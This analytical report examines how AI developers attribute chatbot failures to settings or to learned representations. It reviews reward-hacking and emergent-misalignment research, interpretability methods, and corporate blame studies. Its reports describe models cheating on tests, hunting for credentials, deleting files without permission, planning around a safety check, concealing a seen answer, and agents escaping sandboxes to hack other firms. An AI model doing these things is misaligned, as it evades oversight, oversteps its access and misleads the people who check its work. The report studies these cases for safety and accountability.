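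Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced both results outside Anthropic. They trained Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, on 103 programming problems whose tests were deliberately wrong, so that an honest solution would fail. They ran the training five times for each condition and scored the finished models on ten measures of misconduct, including whether the model would use blackmail to stop a company from installing a system to monitor it and whether it would frame a colleague to gain influence.

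The cheating models' average scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.36, where higher is worse. Models that had learned to cheat with an inoculation prompt scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat. One such prompt said that reward hacking was "considered aligned behavior in this case".

Jose and Stastny then tried to give the model the same idea before reinforcement learning began. They trained it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. The model seemed to have adopted the idea, since it praised reward hacking, defended that view in debates, and approved of its own cheating. Yet after it learned to cheat, its scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, worse than in any run without the documents.

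Jose and Stastny suggest that pretraining had already linked cheating with bad character, and that the documents changed what the model said without breaking that link. They tested only one model on one set of tasks, and used few documents compared with the pretraining text. Still, the result is hard to explain by settings alone. Telling the model that cheating was acceptable protected it in one place but not in another, and its stated opinions did not predict the difference.

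Other attempts to reproduce Anthropic's result have been less successful. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK's AI Security Institute trained four open models. When the prompt described ways to cheat, all four learned to do so, but the wider misconduct was inconsistent. The worst runs in that setup averaged 4% to 6% misalignment. One model reached 12.8% after training on documents about cheating, mostly because it framed the colleague in 65% of trials.

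Golechha and colleagues also saw no clear benefit from inoculation. The prompt that encouraged cheating gave the highest average misalignment, the opposite of Anthropic's result. However, someone replying in the discussion of their work accepted that low rates and wide error bars make it hard to conclude much from this result.

Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, found that cheating spread to almost no other misconduct. They rewarded two models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, for cheating on a wide variety of coding tasks. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before doing so. On the six tests from Anthropic's study, both models scored close to zero for misalignment, except that Kimi sometimes failed the blackmail test, as it had before training. Telling the models that cheating was terrible did not raise the scores either, though it should have if framing were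 all that mattered. Both models did become broadly misaligned when the researchers instead fine-tuned them on bad examples.

Yudelson and Ivanov think their models learned a set of tricks rather than a general disposition, perhaps because the tasks required many different kinds of cheating. They admit their training may have been too weak. One commenter on their post says several earlier attempts to get cheating to spread failed and were never published. If so, the published studies make this spread look more reliable than it is.

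If a model turns hostile after learning to cheat, its developer could blame the reward in a postmortem, and an ablation might well confirm that. But the same kind of reward has made some models hostile and others only dishonest about their code.

### A remedy that both sides can claim

Inoculation prompting is also a lever. Developers can write the prompt without knowing anything about the model's activations, and in at least two studies it prevented serious misconduct. Someone who thinks levers are the real causes can argue that MacDiarmid and colleagues found a second one, because the misconduct required both a reward for cheating and a context that forbade it. On this view, a good postmortem would name both.

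A sceptic can point to the same experiment. The model cheated and was rewarded for it with or without the inoculation prompt, but the prompt changed what it learned from those rewards. Without the prompt, it apparently learned something like "I am the kind of assistant that breaks rules", and with the prompt, only that cheating was allowed on these tasks. These descriptions are guesses, but an explanation needs some difference of this kind to account for why one line of text mattered so much.

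I think the sceptic would have the stronger argument if the question were only about understanding. The arguments are more evenly matched when the question is about preventing harm, because the lever worked before anyone understood it.

Inoculation did not always work fully, though. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a study in which it cut emergent misalignment in GPT-4.1-mini from about 20% to 3%, but suitable prompts could still bring much of it back. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a study that was not about emergent misalignment, in which inoculation made two of six models more likely to carry out explicit requests for the behaviour it was supposed to prevent.

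Some of the apparent benefit may also come from how researchers test it. In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, Riché and Warncke examine seven experiments and warn that researchers can misread such results when the test prompts differ from the training prompts. A model trained with an unusual system prompt may learn to misbehave only when it sees a similar prompt. If the test leaves that prompt out, the model will look better than it is.

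### Explaining a change and explaining a behaviour

Much of the disagreement disappears once we separate the question of why a model's behaviour changed from why it behaves as it does.

Let B(W, S) be the share of offensive replies from a model with weights W under settings S. If a developer changes only the settings, from S₀ to S₁, the change in behaviour is:

B(W, S₁) − B(W, S₀)

The weights are the same in both terms, so a difference in the weights can't have changed the rate. Anthropic was in this situation when it blamed its bugs, as was xAI when it blamed its prompt, and in this sense both companies were probably right.

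The size of the change still depends on W. In an invented example, three prompt lines raise one chatbot's rate of offensive replies from 1 in 1,000 to 50 in 1,000, but raise another's only to 2 in 1,000 from the same starting rate. The lines explain the whole increase in the first chatbot, since removing them would bring its rate back to 1 in 1,000. But an investigator has to know how the two models differ to explain why the same lines had a much larger effect on the first.

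The second question hardly matters for Claude's corrupted tokens, because almost any model would have produced nonsense, but it matters a great deal for Grok. Users wanted to know why the chatbot had started praising Hitler on July 8, and xAI told them. Many presumably also wanted to know why a few lines about tone could make it do so, and whether other lines might have the same effect.

Training levers complicate the first question as well. A new reward or dataset changes the weights from W to W′, and users see the difference between B(W′, S) and B(W, S). The lever explains why the weights changed, but the experiments on emergent misalignment suggest that developers can't reliably work out from the lever what the weights changed into.

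### If the behaviour comes back

One way to check an explanation is to see whether the behaviour returns after the fix. If it returns without the setting that supposedly caused it, something else can also produce it. The Nerdy prompt does badly on this test as an explanation for the goblins, because they became more common in a model that OpenAI never released with that prompt.

Anthropic had a similar experience with its own code. In December 2024, it found that its servers occasionally dropped the most probable token, and it added a workaround. In August 2025, it traced the fault to a mismatch in numerical precision between parts of the calculation. It fixed the mismatch and removed the workaround, believing it had solved the root cause. But the workaround had also been hiding the fault in the approximate method of finding likely tokens, and that fault now began to affect users.

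The recurrence showed that the first diagnosis was incomplete, but the deeper cause was another piece of faulty code. So a recurring failure is a reason to keep investigating, but it doesn't indicate whether the cause is inside the model.

Sometimes a failure only seems to return. Claude's users complained of worse answers in both 2025 and 2026, but the causes were unrelated. Soon after xAI's apology, Grok 4 replied "Hitler" whenever users asked only for its surname, according to *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior*. That looked like the July failure again. The Decoder reported that xAI said Grok 4 had no surname, searched the web for one, and found a viral meme about "MechaHitler". If so, the outdated instructions could have been permanently removed. The two failures may still be related, since in both cases Grok took up extremist material it came across. A disposition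 to do that would explain both, though two incidents in different models are weak evidence for one.

If a failure doesn't recur after a fix, that doesn't prove the diagnosis was correct either. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on ordinary helpful conversations mixed with insecure code, which made up 20% of the data. On the usual test questions, fewer than 0.4% of answers were misaligned, so a developer would probably have declared the model safe. But when the system prompt asked for answers as Python code, the rate was 22.3%. In another experiment, the training data combined harmless recipes with poisonous recipes for fish. The model behaved well when a user was bored on a road trip, but gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

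Inoculated models had the same weakness. The inoculation prompt could bring the misconduct back, and so could prompts with a similar form but the opposite meaning. Dubiński and colleagues still think the method can be worth using, because it often lowers the rate of misconduct even when those cues are present. But to find out whether a behaviour is gone, a developer should test the model in conditions like those in which it learned the behaviour.

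Recurrence is also weaker evidence against a diagnosis that blames a reward. The reward's effects remain in the weights after the developer removes it, as they did with the goblins, so the behaviour can continue even if the diagnosis was right.

Investigators can often learn more by restoring a suspected setting than by waiting. Doctors who suspect that a drug caused a rash sometimes stop the drug, wait for the rash to clear, and then cautiously give it again. Anthropic did something similar when it tested its prompt with and without the length limit on two models and found the same drop in both. xAI could give its three lines to Grok and to several other companies' models, and count the offensive replies. If all of them began praising Hitler, xAI would have good grounds for saying the fault didn't depend on the model. If only Grok did, the lines would still explain the timing, but xAI would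 have to examine Grok itself to explain why they had that effect.

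## Could investigators have named a learned representation?

Investigators probably could have named a learned representation for three of the ten failures: ChatGPT's flattery, Grok's praise of Hitler and the goblin habit. In June 2025, researchers at OpenAI described a pattern inside GPT-4o that made the model malicious when they strengthened it. The month before, OpenAI had explained GPT-4o's flattery without mentioning the model's internals. But evidence of this kind is harder to interpret than a change log, and it probably wouldn't have changed the first repair in any of the ten cases.

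### What an investigator would have to show

Take the chatbot that praised the café. Before looking inside it, an investigator has to reproduce the failure often enough to measure a rate.

The investigator then needs a candidate pattern. At each layer of the model, the activations for one token form a long list of numbers, and a single number rarely corresponds to a single concept. Researchers therefore look for directions, which are combinations of those numbers that rise and fall together. The simplest method, used to find the sycophancy direction in OLMo-3, subtracts the average activations over candid answers from the average over flattering ones to give a direction *v*. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes an automated version called *persona vectors*, which needs only a plain-language description of the trait.

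This method finds whatever separates the two sets of answers. If the flattering answers are also longer and more cheerful, v will partly represent length and cheerfulness. The investigator also has to choose the trait in advance. The textbook mentions later work that built ten vectors from the "Big Five" personality traits and found that they could be added together. So an investigator might describe the same gushing answer as flattery or as a mixture of agreeableness and extraversion, and find directions to support either description.

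A *sparse autoencoder* doesn't require a trait in advance. It is a separate network that researchers train to rewrite each set of activations as a sum of a few directions from a very large stock:

a ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here b is a constant, each d is a fixed direction, and each f measures how active that direction is. For any one token, nearly all the f values are zero. Researchers call the directions *features* and work out what each one stands for by reading the texts that activate it most. In a plain-language article, OpenAI describes features as "often human-interpretable", so there may be many that nobody can interpret. The sum is also only approximate, and part of the cause could be in the unlabeled remainder.

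A direction that is more active during flattery is only correlated with it. To test whether the direction affects the answers, the investigator can use *steering*, which adds a multiple of the direction, αv, to the activations, as the OLMo-3 researchers did. A positive α strengthens the direction and a negative α suppresses it. If strengthening it makes a candid model flatter people, the direction can produce flattery. If suppressing it makes the flattering model candid, that is much better evidence that the direction was producing the flattery.

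Steering can also stop flattery even when the direction is unrelated to flattery, because a large enough push in almost any direction reduces a model's writing to nonsense. Investigators therefore check that the answers remain coherent and compare the result with pushes in unrelated directions. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic took some of its unrelated directions from pairs of sentences about a train arriving at a station and leaving it.

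A pattern that passes these tests should also control flattery in conversations that the investigator didn't use to find it, such as ones about poems or tax law. For a postmortem, the pattern also has to be stronger after the update than before, because of something in the update. Otherwise the investigator can explain why the chatbot flatters people but not why it started that week.

### The toxic persona in GPT-4o

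In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues completed most of these steps for a failure they had created on purpose. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. Like the models trained on insecure code, the copies became broadly malicious. One copy trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

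The researchers had a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features for GPT-4o's middle layer. They gave the original model and the misaligned copies the same 44 prompts and ranked the features by how much more active they were in the copies. They then steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 features and selected the ten that produced the most misconduct with no more than 10% incoherent answers.

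The most powerful feature responded to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made ordinary GPT-4o answer like a comic-book villain, and suppressing it in the misaligned copies reduced their misconduct. It was also very active when users asked a chatbot to play a character to get around its rules. Wang and colleagues called this feature the "toxic persona". Several of the other nine involved sarcasm, including one for satirical bad advice.

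This finding explains how training on bad car advice could lead a model to suggest bank robbery, which a list of levers can't explain. From its pretraining text, a model may learn patterns for many kinds of character, including villains. Strengthening the villain pattern makes bad car advice more likely, so training on such advice strengthens the pattern, and the villain's other habits become more likely too. The researchers found similar effects when they used reinforcement learning to reward wrong answers. A reward is a number and carries far less information than a written example, so it would be surprising if it could teach a model villainy from scratch.

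The feature also worked on models that the researchers hadn't used to find it. They mixed bad examples into good training data in different proportions. With 5% bad data, the toxic persona feature was already substantially more active, though the models still scored 0% on the misalignment test. The test first detected misalignment at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. Another model, which had learned to cheat on programming tasks, also scored 0% on that test, but the feature was more active and other tests found more deception. A company could measure a feature like this in its next model to check whether a failure was about to return.

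However, blaming the toxic persona alone would be too simple, because each set of bad data produced its own mixture of misconduct and no single feature reproduced any of these mixtures. Strengthening the toxic persona led to more illegal recommendations but did not increase factual errors, whereas strengthening a feature for satire did.

The researchers had also looked only at features that became *more* active. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* covers those that became less active after training on bad advice. Several related to helpful assistants, and steering experiments linked them to good behaviour. The model may have gained a villain persona, lost its assistant persona, or both, since strengthening one pattern could weaken the other. But a postmortem would probably give only one of these as the cause, so an investigator who looks inside the model still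 faces the problem of causal selection.

The most effective repair in the study didn't use the feature. When the researchers trained a misaligned model on about 120 examples of secure code, its misalignment score fell to 0.1%. Training on a similar amount of correct health advice lowered the score to 0.5%, but that model still wrote insecure code more often than the one trained on secure code. A company that checked only the misalignment score would have thought both models were fixed.

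Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their case was fairly easy. They already knew what the misconduct was, another model could recognise it, and the two versions they compared differed only by a short, narrow round of training. A commercial update like the one that made ChatGPT flatter people changes much more, so an investigator would have many more altered features to sort through. The researchers also ranked the features using only the fine-tuning data, as if they didn't know what the misconduct was. The toxic persona and three sarcasm features were still in the top 100. Someone reading descriptions of those 100 features might well have noticed the toxic persona, but the researchers don't know whether they could have shown that it mattered without a test for the misconduct.

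### Which feature produced this answer?

A postmortem has to explain answers that a model actually gave. Dupre la Tour and Mossing describe a method better suited to this in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (2025). They have the model answer the same prompt several times, pair a bad answer with a good one, and estimate which features made the bad one more likely. The method needs only one model, so an investigator could use it when there is no earlier version to compare.

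Removing two million features one at a time would be too expensive, so they use an approximation. For a feature with direction d, its contribution at one token of the prompt is:

δ = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

The vector a holds the activations at that token, and ā is their average over many prompts. The gradient g measures how the model's loss on the bad answer changes with the activations, and the loss is lower when the answer is more probable. So the first bracket shows whether the feature would make the answer more likely, and the second shows whether the feature was unusually active.

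Suppose the first bracket is −0.35 and the second is 2 (both numbers are invented). Then δ is 0.7, so returning the feature to its average level would raise the loss by about 0.7 and roughly halve the answer's probability. If the feature had already been at its average level, δ would be zero, even if strengthening the feature could produce a lot of flattery. This is useful to investigators, who want to know what did produce the answer. The estimate assumes the loss changes linearly, so it can be badly wrong when the loss curves sharply. The researchers therefore averaged it over tokens and many pairs of answers, then used steering to test the top 100 features.

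One of Dupre la Tour and Mossing's two test models sometimes validated a simulated user's beliefs when it should not have, which is close to ChatGPT's problem in 2025. Using 148 pairs of answers, they found many features that reduced this behavior when suppressed, or produced it in a well-behaved model when strengthened. Their method found more such features than the earlier approach of ranking features by how much their activity had changed.

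The top feature, which the researchers called "provocative", was oddly most active on heated political argument. The words most closely linked to it included "outrage", "screaming" and "unacceptable". It also ranked first for their other test model, which gave false health information and had become broadly misaligned. Strengthening it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%, more than any other feature they tested.

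If OpenAI had found this in ChatGPT, it would have had to explain in its postmortem why a pattern for political outrage made the chatbot call a bad café plan inspired. Perhaps the feature represents excess in general, which gushing praise and villainy share. Or it might make a model exaggerate whatever the conversation already invites, with something else determining whether the result is flattery or malice. The finding that strengthening the feature produces bad behaviour fits both explanations. Dupre la Tour and Mossing write only that the overlap "warrants further attention".

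### Looking inside Claude when it misbehaves

OpenAI's researchers mostly studied models they had made misbehave. Anthropic has used similar methods to study unintended misconduct, and has published the results in system cards. The card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 has more than 20 pages on studies of the model's internals. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, features for concepts such as "fake or suspicious content" grew stronger during training. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed such features, the model mentioned being tested less often and, in some cases, misbehaved more.

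This finding about a learned representation matters in practice because some of the model's good test results may have depended on its recognising the tests. Anthropic continued this work in later cards. The Claude Opus 4.5 card includes a follow-up on cases where the model deceived people by leaving things out, and by Opus 4.6 Anthropic was describing interpretability methods as "practical tools" for investigating behaviour.

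The Mythos Preview card (2026) contains the most detailed analysis. In one incident, a user asked an early version of the model to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature, but the model didn't have the credentials to sign it. The user replied, "But you did it before!" The model then searched for credentials and tried to extract them from another program's memory. Meanwhile, features for security risks, unsafe code and persisting after failure were active. Anthropic speculates that the drive to finish the task outweighed the risk, but reports no test of this.

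It did test causes for a broader group of incidents, in which the model took destructive actions such as deleting files without permission. Anthropic's researchers cut the transcripts just before each action, then had the model continue many times while they steered it with different vectors. Vectors for calm emotions, such as "peaceful" and "relaxed", made the model deliberate less and take destructive actions more often. Vectors for frustration and paranoia had the opposite effect, as did those for "cautious" and "perfectionist" characters. The emotion vectors come from stories about characters who feel the emotion, and don't show that the model feels anything. Without steering, positive emotion vectors were also more active just before a destructive action than before a harmless pause to think.

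Here the steering results and the unsteered readings agree, and they concern misconduct that nobody had planted. This is probably the closest a developer has come to naming a learned representation as a cause of a real failure. Investigators would probably not have learned from a change log that calm made the model more destructive. But Anthropic doesn't say that it used the finding to repair anything. It believes the final version of the model misbehaved in these ways much less, but doesn't attribute the reduction to changes in the calm vectors.

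Monitoring internals during training did lead to some remedies. Anthropic had an automated system flag transcripts in which features for concepts such as deception were unusually active, and it sometimes corrected the training problems this revealed. In one flagged transcript, the model had to delete some files, but a bug in the exercise left it without a deletion tool, so it emptied the files instead. A feature for "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" became active while it considered doing this. Anthropic worried that rewarding such a workaround could teach the model to ignore restrictions more generally. The developer can fix a faulty exercise like this one, so here reading the internals leads to a lever the developer controls.

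Anthropic had less success using representations to trace the misconduct back to training. It compared the model before and after its later training, but had difficulty attributing the changes in behaviour to particular features. A feature's effect on behaviour often changed as training continued, and the features that most affected behaviour weren't clearly the ones whose activity had shifted. A plain text search of the training data for key phrases and commands from the misconduct sometimes worked better, and it found examples that had reinforced very similar actions.

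This is good evidence for the view that levers are the real causes, since it comes from a company that had looked inside the model first. But it covers only some of the misconduct, and a text search will miss training examples that encourage the same tendency in different words. Concept Influence, a method the research group FAR.AI lists in *All Publications*, is meant to help search training data by using directions inside the model instead of individual examples of its behaviour. An investigator could look for the data that strengthened a flattery direction even if no phrase in it matched the flattering answers.

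### One reading, several explanations

In Anthropic's experiment, suppressing the feature for "unsafe and risky code" reduced the model's hunt for credentials, but so did strengthening it, which we would expect to prolong the hunt if the feature were behind it. The model pursued the task by ordinary means when the feature was suppressed, and often stopped and refused, calling the task unsafe, when it was strengthened. In some other settings, strengthening the feature by a moderate amount increased the misconduct, and strengthening it further led to refusals. Anthropic interprets the feature as carrying both the idea of a forbidden action and a negative judgment of it. A postmortem that called the feature a cause of the hunt would also have to state how active it was.

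In another incident, an automatic safety check blocked Mythos Preview from writing a dangerous setting into a script. The model accepted the decision and then planned a way around it. Features for evasion, secrecy and policy violations became active. Anthropic also used an *activation verbalizer*, a model trained to describe activations in words, though it can invent details. Its descriptions presented the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the features registered the evasion but didn't show that the model treated it as wrong. That is reasonable, but investigators with only the features might have concluded that the model was deliberately breaking rules, and those with only the verbalizer might have concluded that it saw nothing wrong with the workaround.

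In its later system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that its interpretability analyses indicate the model "is aware that these actions are transgressive". This is a stronger claim than saying that a feature for rule-breaking was active, because a feature can also be active when the model is reading about a concept or writing fiction that involves it. Anthropic had to discard such transcripts when it monitored training.

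Internal readings can still add information that the text doesn't contain. An early version of Mythos Preview had been told not to look at database records that held the answer to its task. It wrote a search that was too broad, saw the answer, and submitted it without saying so. No worrying features were active when it wrote the search, which supports the view that it saw the answer by accident. Features for cheating became active once the answer appeared. However, investigators didn't need these features to detect the cover-up, because the model had written that its margin of error should look "tight but not implausibly tight".

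Anthropic faced a harder question after Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library during a security exercise in 2026. In its chain of thought, the model repeatedly called the internet it had reached a simulation. Anthropic looked for signs in the activations that this was not its real assessment:

| What Anthropic looked for | How often it appeared |
|---|---|
| Patterns for words such as "probably" where the text called the environment simulated | 11.6% of token positions, against 8.2% in a comparison set |
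| Descriptions of the activations as showing a real environment while the text called it simulated | 44 of 234 actions (19%) |
| A repeated sign of rationalisation in answers to follow-up questions | 103 of 2,430 answers (4%) |

Most of the readings show no conflict between the activations and the text, and the difference in the first row is small. The descriptions in the other two rows come from a tool that, like the verbalizer, can make things up. Anthropic also points out that the last row's description of the model as "building a justification" may only describe the text, because the model was writing an argument that it was in a simulation. A second model involved in a similar incident provides a better comparison. The sign appeared in 10 of 210 answers where that model said it would not attack a real target but continued anyway, and didn't reliably appear in answers where the model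 acknowledged the target was real and stopped.

Anthropic called its internal evidence on Mythos 5 inconclusive by itself and "weakly suggestive" that the model's statements did not fully match its internal state. It put more trust in the chain of thought and the model's answers to questions, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. Anthropic was this cautious even though it had full access to the weights, its own interpretability tools, and a serious incident to explain. Such doubts may help explain why a developer would leave this kind of evidence out of a public postmortem, though Anthropic published its evidence and stated the doubts.

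### Can the work keep up with an incident?

OpenAI returned users to the earlier GPT-4o within about a day and published its longer explanation of the flattery the same week. Few investigators could find a representation, test it on new cases and trace it to training in that time. Anthropic's work on the break-ins shows a more realistic pace. It published its first account on July 30 and its analysis of the activations more than a month later. Anthropic said it had limited the first analysis so it could disclose the incidents quickly. In the later report, it also withdrew strong claims about what Claude had believed, which it had based only on what the model wrote.

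A developer can do some of the work before anything goes wrong. It can train a sparse autoencoder for a model and use it for every later incident, or keep vectors for sycophancy and hostility and measure them in each new version. Investigators could then compare the activity of known features before and after an update, which requires no steering. This would give them a list of possible causes, which they could report as unconfirmed in the first postmortem and test for a second.

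These tools can also become outdated as a model is trained further. OpenAI trained its autoencoder on GPT-4o's pretraining data and found that it still worked after brief fine-tuning, but Wang and colleagues warn that longer training might require other methods. Two tools can also disagree about the same model, which an investigator with only one of them would not discover. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic used both a direction and a verbalizer to detect whether the model represented a conversation as a test, and the two tools' results were only weakly correlated.

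### Which of the ten failures could have had an internal explanation?

The judgments below are this report's own. They assume that each developer could access its own model's weights and use methods published by about that time.

| Failure | Could the developer have looked? | What an internal finding might have settled |
|---|---|---|
| Tay, 2016; Bing, 2023 | No, the main methods came later | Whether Tay had absorbed the abuse; why Bing became hostile |
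| ChatGPT's nonsense, 2024; Claude's degraded answers, 2025 | Yes, but with little reason to | Almost nothing, since the faults were in the serving systems |
| Grok on "white genocide", 2025 | Yes, but with little reason to | Why one instruction affected unrelated conversations |
| Gemini's refusals, 2024 | Only as an experiment | Whether the model misread prompts as sensitive or refused too readily |
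| AI Overviews, 2024 | Only as an experiment | Whether the model represented the page about rocks as satire |
| ChatGPT's flattery, 2025 | Probably | Whether a pattern for agreement grew stronger in the update |
| Grok's praise of Hitler, 2025 | Probably | Whether three prompt lines activated a hostile character |
| The goblin habit, 2026 | Yes | Whether the model had learned a word, a taste for whimsy or a character |

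The AI Overviews case shows how an internal finding could guide a later repair. Google responded to the advice about eating rocks by limiting satirical sources. OpenAI has since found features for satire in GPT-4o, and Google's model may have had a similar one. If such a feature was active when the model read the page, the model had detected the satire but still summarised it as advice, so Google could have trained it to use that information. If the feature was inactive, limiting satirical sources was the better plan, at least until Google had a model that could recognise satire. In 2024, though, researchers were still working out how to apply these methods to large models, and few people would have delayed the filter to find out whether the feature was active.

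The flattery is the strongest case for a missed opportunity. OpenAI had GPT-4o from before and after the update, many examples of the behaviour, and researchers who published a feature analysis of the same model the following month. They could have compared the two versions and looked for features that became more active when users stated opinions. The update was broader than the fine-tuning in their study, so the comparison might have produced a confusing list of features. Restoring the old model first would still have been right. But OpenAI did not say whether it would keep the thumbs-up reward. A feature that predicted flattery would have let it compare future models trained with and without that reward, perhaps before any user saw them.

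xAI could have run Grok with and without the three prompt lines and measured activity along a direction that represents hostile characters. GPT-4o's toxic persona feature activates strongly on prompts that ask a chatbot to play a role, so instructions to be blunt, engaging and human could plausibly have had a similar effect on Grok. A positive result would have connected those instructions to Nazism. xAI would have deleted the lines anyway, but it could then have checked every new prompt for the same effect, including prompts that mention neither bluntness nor politics.

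With the goblins, the choice of repair depended more directly on what the model had learned, because filtering out creature words might not remove a broader tendency toward whimsy. OpenAI could have tested for that tendency by finding the features active just before the model wrote "goblin" in an ordinary answer, suppressing them, and checking whether only the creatures disappeared or the other whimsy did too.

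## Do companies gain by describing failures as fixable?

When a company blames a failure on a lever it controls, readers can infer that it knows the cause, has fixed it and still has a sound product. Saying that it does not know what the model learned would support none of those inferences, though this may be just as true of the same failure. OpenAI's goblin article named a reward and said that OpenAI had removed it. OpenAI could also have checked whether its models had learned a broader tendency toward whimsy, but few readers would have noticed the omission. According to the incentive argument, companies blame levers because of what readers infer, and would do so even if they had good evidence about a learned representation.

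A company can truthfully say that it found and removed a bad reward, and readers may still wrongly conclude that the behaviour has gone. OpenAI avoided giving this impression by disclosing that GPT-5.5 needed an instruction to stop mentioning goblins.

In 2026, the Israeli contractor Irregular Security gave a reassuring explanation after AI agents from several developers escaped onto the internet during security tests it oversaw. In Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*, its chief executive, Dan Lahav, blames a configuration error, not the models. He called the fix "actually very straightforward" and said it took less than a day. Bloomberg adds that he has disclosed few technical details. A missing barrier explains how the agents got out, but it doesn't by itself explain why some of them then hacked other organisations.

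### Blaming the model instead

Many critics of AI companies make nearly the opposite accusation, that blaming the AI shifts responsibility away from the company. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, thought that describing the AI as acting on its own deflected some of the criticism from OpenAI. "It is a human decision to switch off specific safeguards," he says in KTVU's *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue*. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the media researcher Johannes Klingebiel sums up the company's message as "it went rogue, so it's not us to blame".

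Bernard Montel of the security company Tenable argues in TechRadar's *‘Calling an AI agent “rogue” is a dangerous way of deflecting blame’* that the word "rogue" gives companies a scapegoat. A columnist makes a similar complaint in The Irish Times' *Humans must always be responsible for AI* (2026), written after an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health website. OpenAI's spokesman had said its "models took actions we did not intend", but people at OpenAI had chosen the assignment and designed the guardrails.

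A fair test of whether companies explain failures evasively must specify in advance whether they would be expected to blame a setting or the model. If both count as evasion, no explanation could count against the charge. One possibility is that companies would blame settings for embarrassing failures and the model for impressive ones. Flattery makes a chatbot look defective, whereas breaking into a server makes a model look dangerous but also capable. Heather Ceylan, the head of information security at the software company Box, wrote that the Hugging Face announcement let OpenAI "showcase unprecedented, frightening capability" while presenting itself as responsible.

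OpenAI's statements about the Hugging Face incident only partly fit that prediction. In an early blog post quoted by KQED, the company called for stronger model alignment as well as better monitoring and better protections during evaluations. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the models' actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks" and says the models were running under reduced safeguards. OpenAI therefore blamed both the models and the controls around them. But "misaligned" describes only what the models did, so even a company accused of blaming its model had not identified a cause inside it.

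### How firms explain bad results

Researchers outside AI have studied corporate explanations since at least the 1970s, often by classifying the reasons executives give in annual letters to shareholders (reviewed in Hooghiemstra, 2003). Bettman and Weitz (1983) examined 181 letters published in 1972 and 1974. Using categories from the psychologist Bernard Weiner, they recorded whether each stated cause was internal to the company, likely to last, and controllable by managers. Managers credited good results to causes with all three traits and blamed bad results on causes that were external, temporary and uncontrollable. In an earlier study of 82 food-processing companies, the less successful ones complained about the weather and government price controls.

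*Self‐Serving Attributions in Corporate Annual Reports* (Tsang, 2002) found the same general pattern in 208 reports from Singapore. But Tsang notes that Bettman and Weitz's data do not settle whether managers were protecting themselves or reasoning honestly from the information they had. Clapham and Schwenk, who studied 20 electricity and gas companies, favoured the second explanation. Managers choose actions that they expect to succeed, so when results are bad, they look for something that interfered. Similarly, if a chatbot trained to be honest flatters people, its developer could in good faith look for something that interfered with the training, such as a bug or a new reward.

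In seven of the ten explanations, the developer mainly blamed something of its own, contrary to the usual corporate pattern. Microsoft and Google followed that pattern in the other three, mostly blaming users and the web for the failures of Tay, Bing and AI Overviews.

Salancik and Meindl (1984) suggest why a company might choose to accept blame. They compared companies with steady and erratic results in a sample of 18 companies over 18 years. Managers of the erratic companies claimed responsibility for both good and bad results more often. Salancik and Meindl argue that these managers lacked real control and were trying to look as though they had it. When they blamed outside events, they also announced executive changes, which implied that somebody was dealing with the problem. Erratic companies that blamed their environment later had worse profits than those that blamed themselves.

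AI developers are in a similar position to those managers, because they can't fully predict what a round of training will teach a model. A developer who says "we set the reward wrongly" sounds more in control than one who says "training sometimes does this". But the finding about managers may not hold everywhere. According to Hooghiemstra, a study of 50 Belgian companies found that the erratic ones were *more* inclined to blame outside causes.

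Lee, Peterson and Tiedens (2004) analysed 21 years of shareholder letters from 14 companies in pharmaceuticals, food and drink, and industrial equipment. Most blamed outside causes for bad results, as in earlier studies. But companies that gave internal, controllable and specific reasons had better share prices a year later, according to *CFO*. The Business Journal's *Companies Benefit by Accepting Blame for Poor Performance* reports that a hypothetical investor who bought the five companies that blamed themselves most would have earned 14% to 19% more than one who bought the five that blamed others most.

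"Internal, controllable and specific" describes "three infrastructure bugs" or an unauthorised change to a prompt well, so the study is a better guide to AI postmortems than the usual finding that firms blame outsiders. It also suggests why a developer might name a lever but not a representation, even though both are internal. In Weiner's scheme, effort and ability are both internal causes of a student's exam result, but effort can change by the next exam, whereas a lack of ability tends to last. A faulty prompt is like a lack of effort, but a tendency the model has learned is more like a lack of ability, because customers would expect to see it again.

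Ten companies in a hypothetical portfolio are weak evidence about cause and effect, though. Tiedens told CFO that executives who really believe a mistake was theirs will probably also change their behaviour, and that change could raise the share price even if the letter had no effect. The researchers also ran an experiment, described in Aerossurance's *Psychology of Responsibility*, in which people read one of two annual reports from a fictional company. Readers thought better of the company when its managers admitted to being unprepared for market conditions than when they blamed new laws, and better management can't explain the difference because the company didn't exist.

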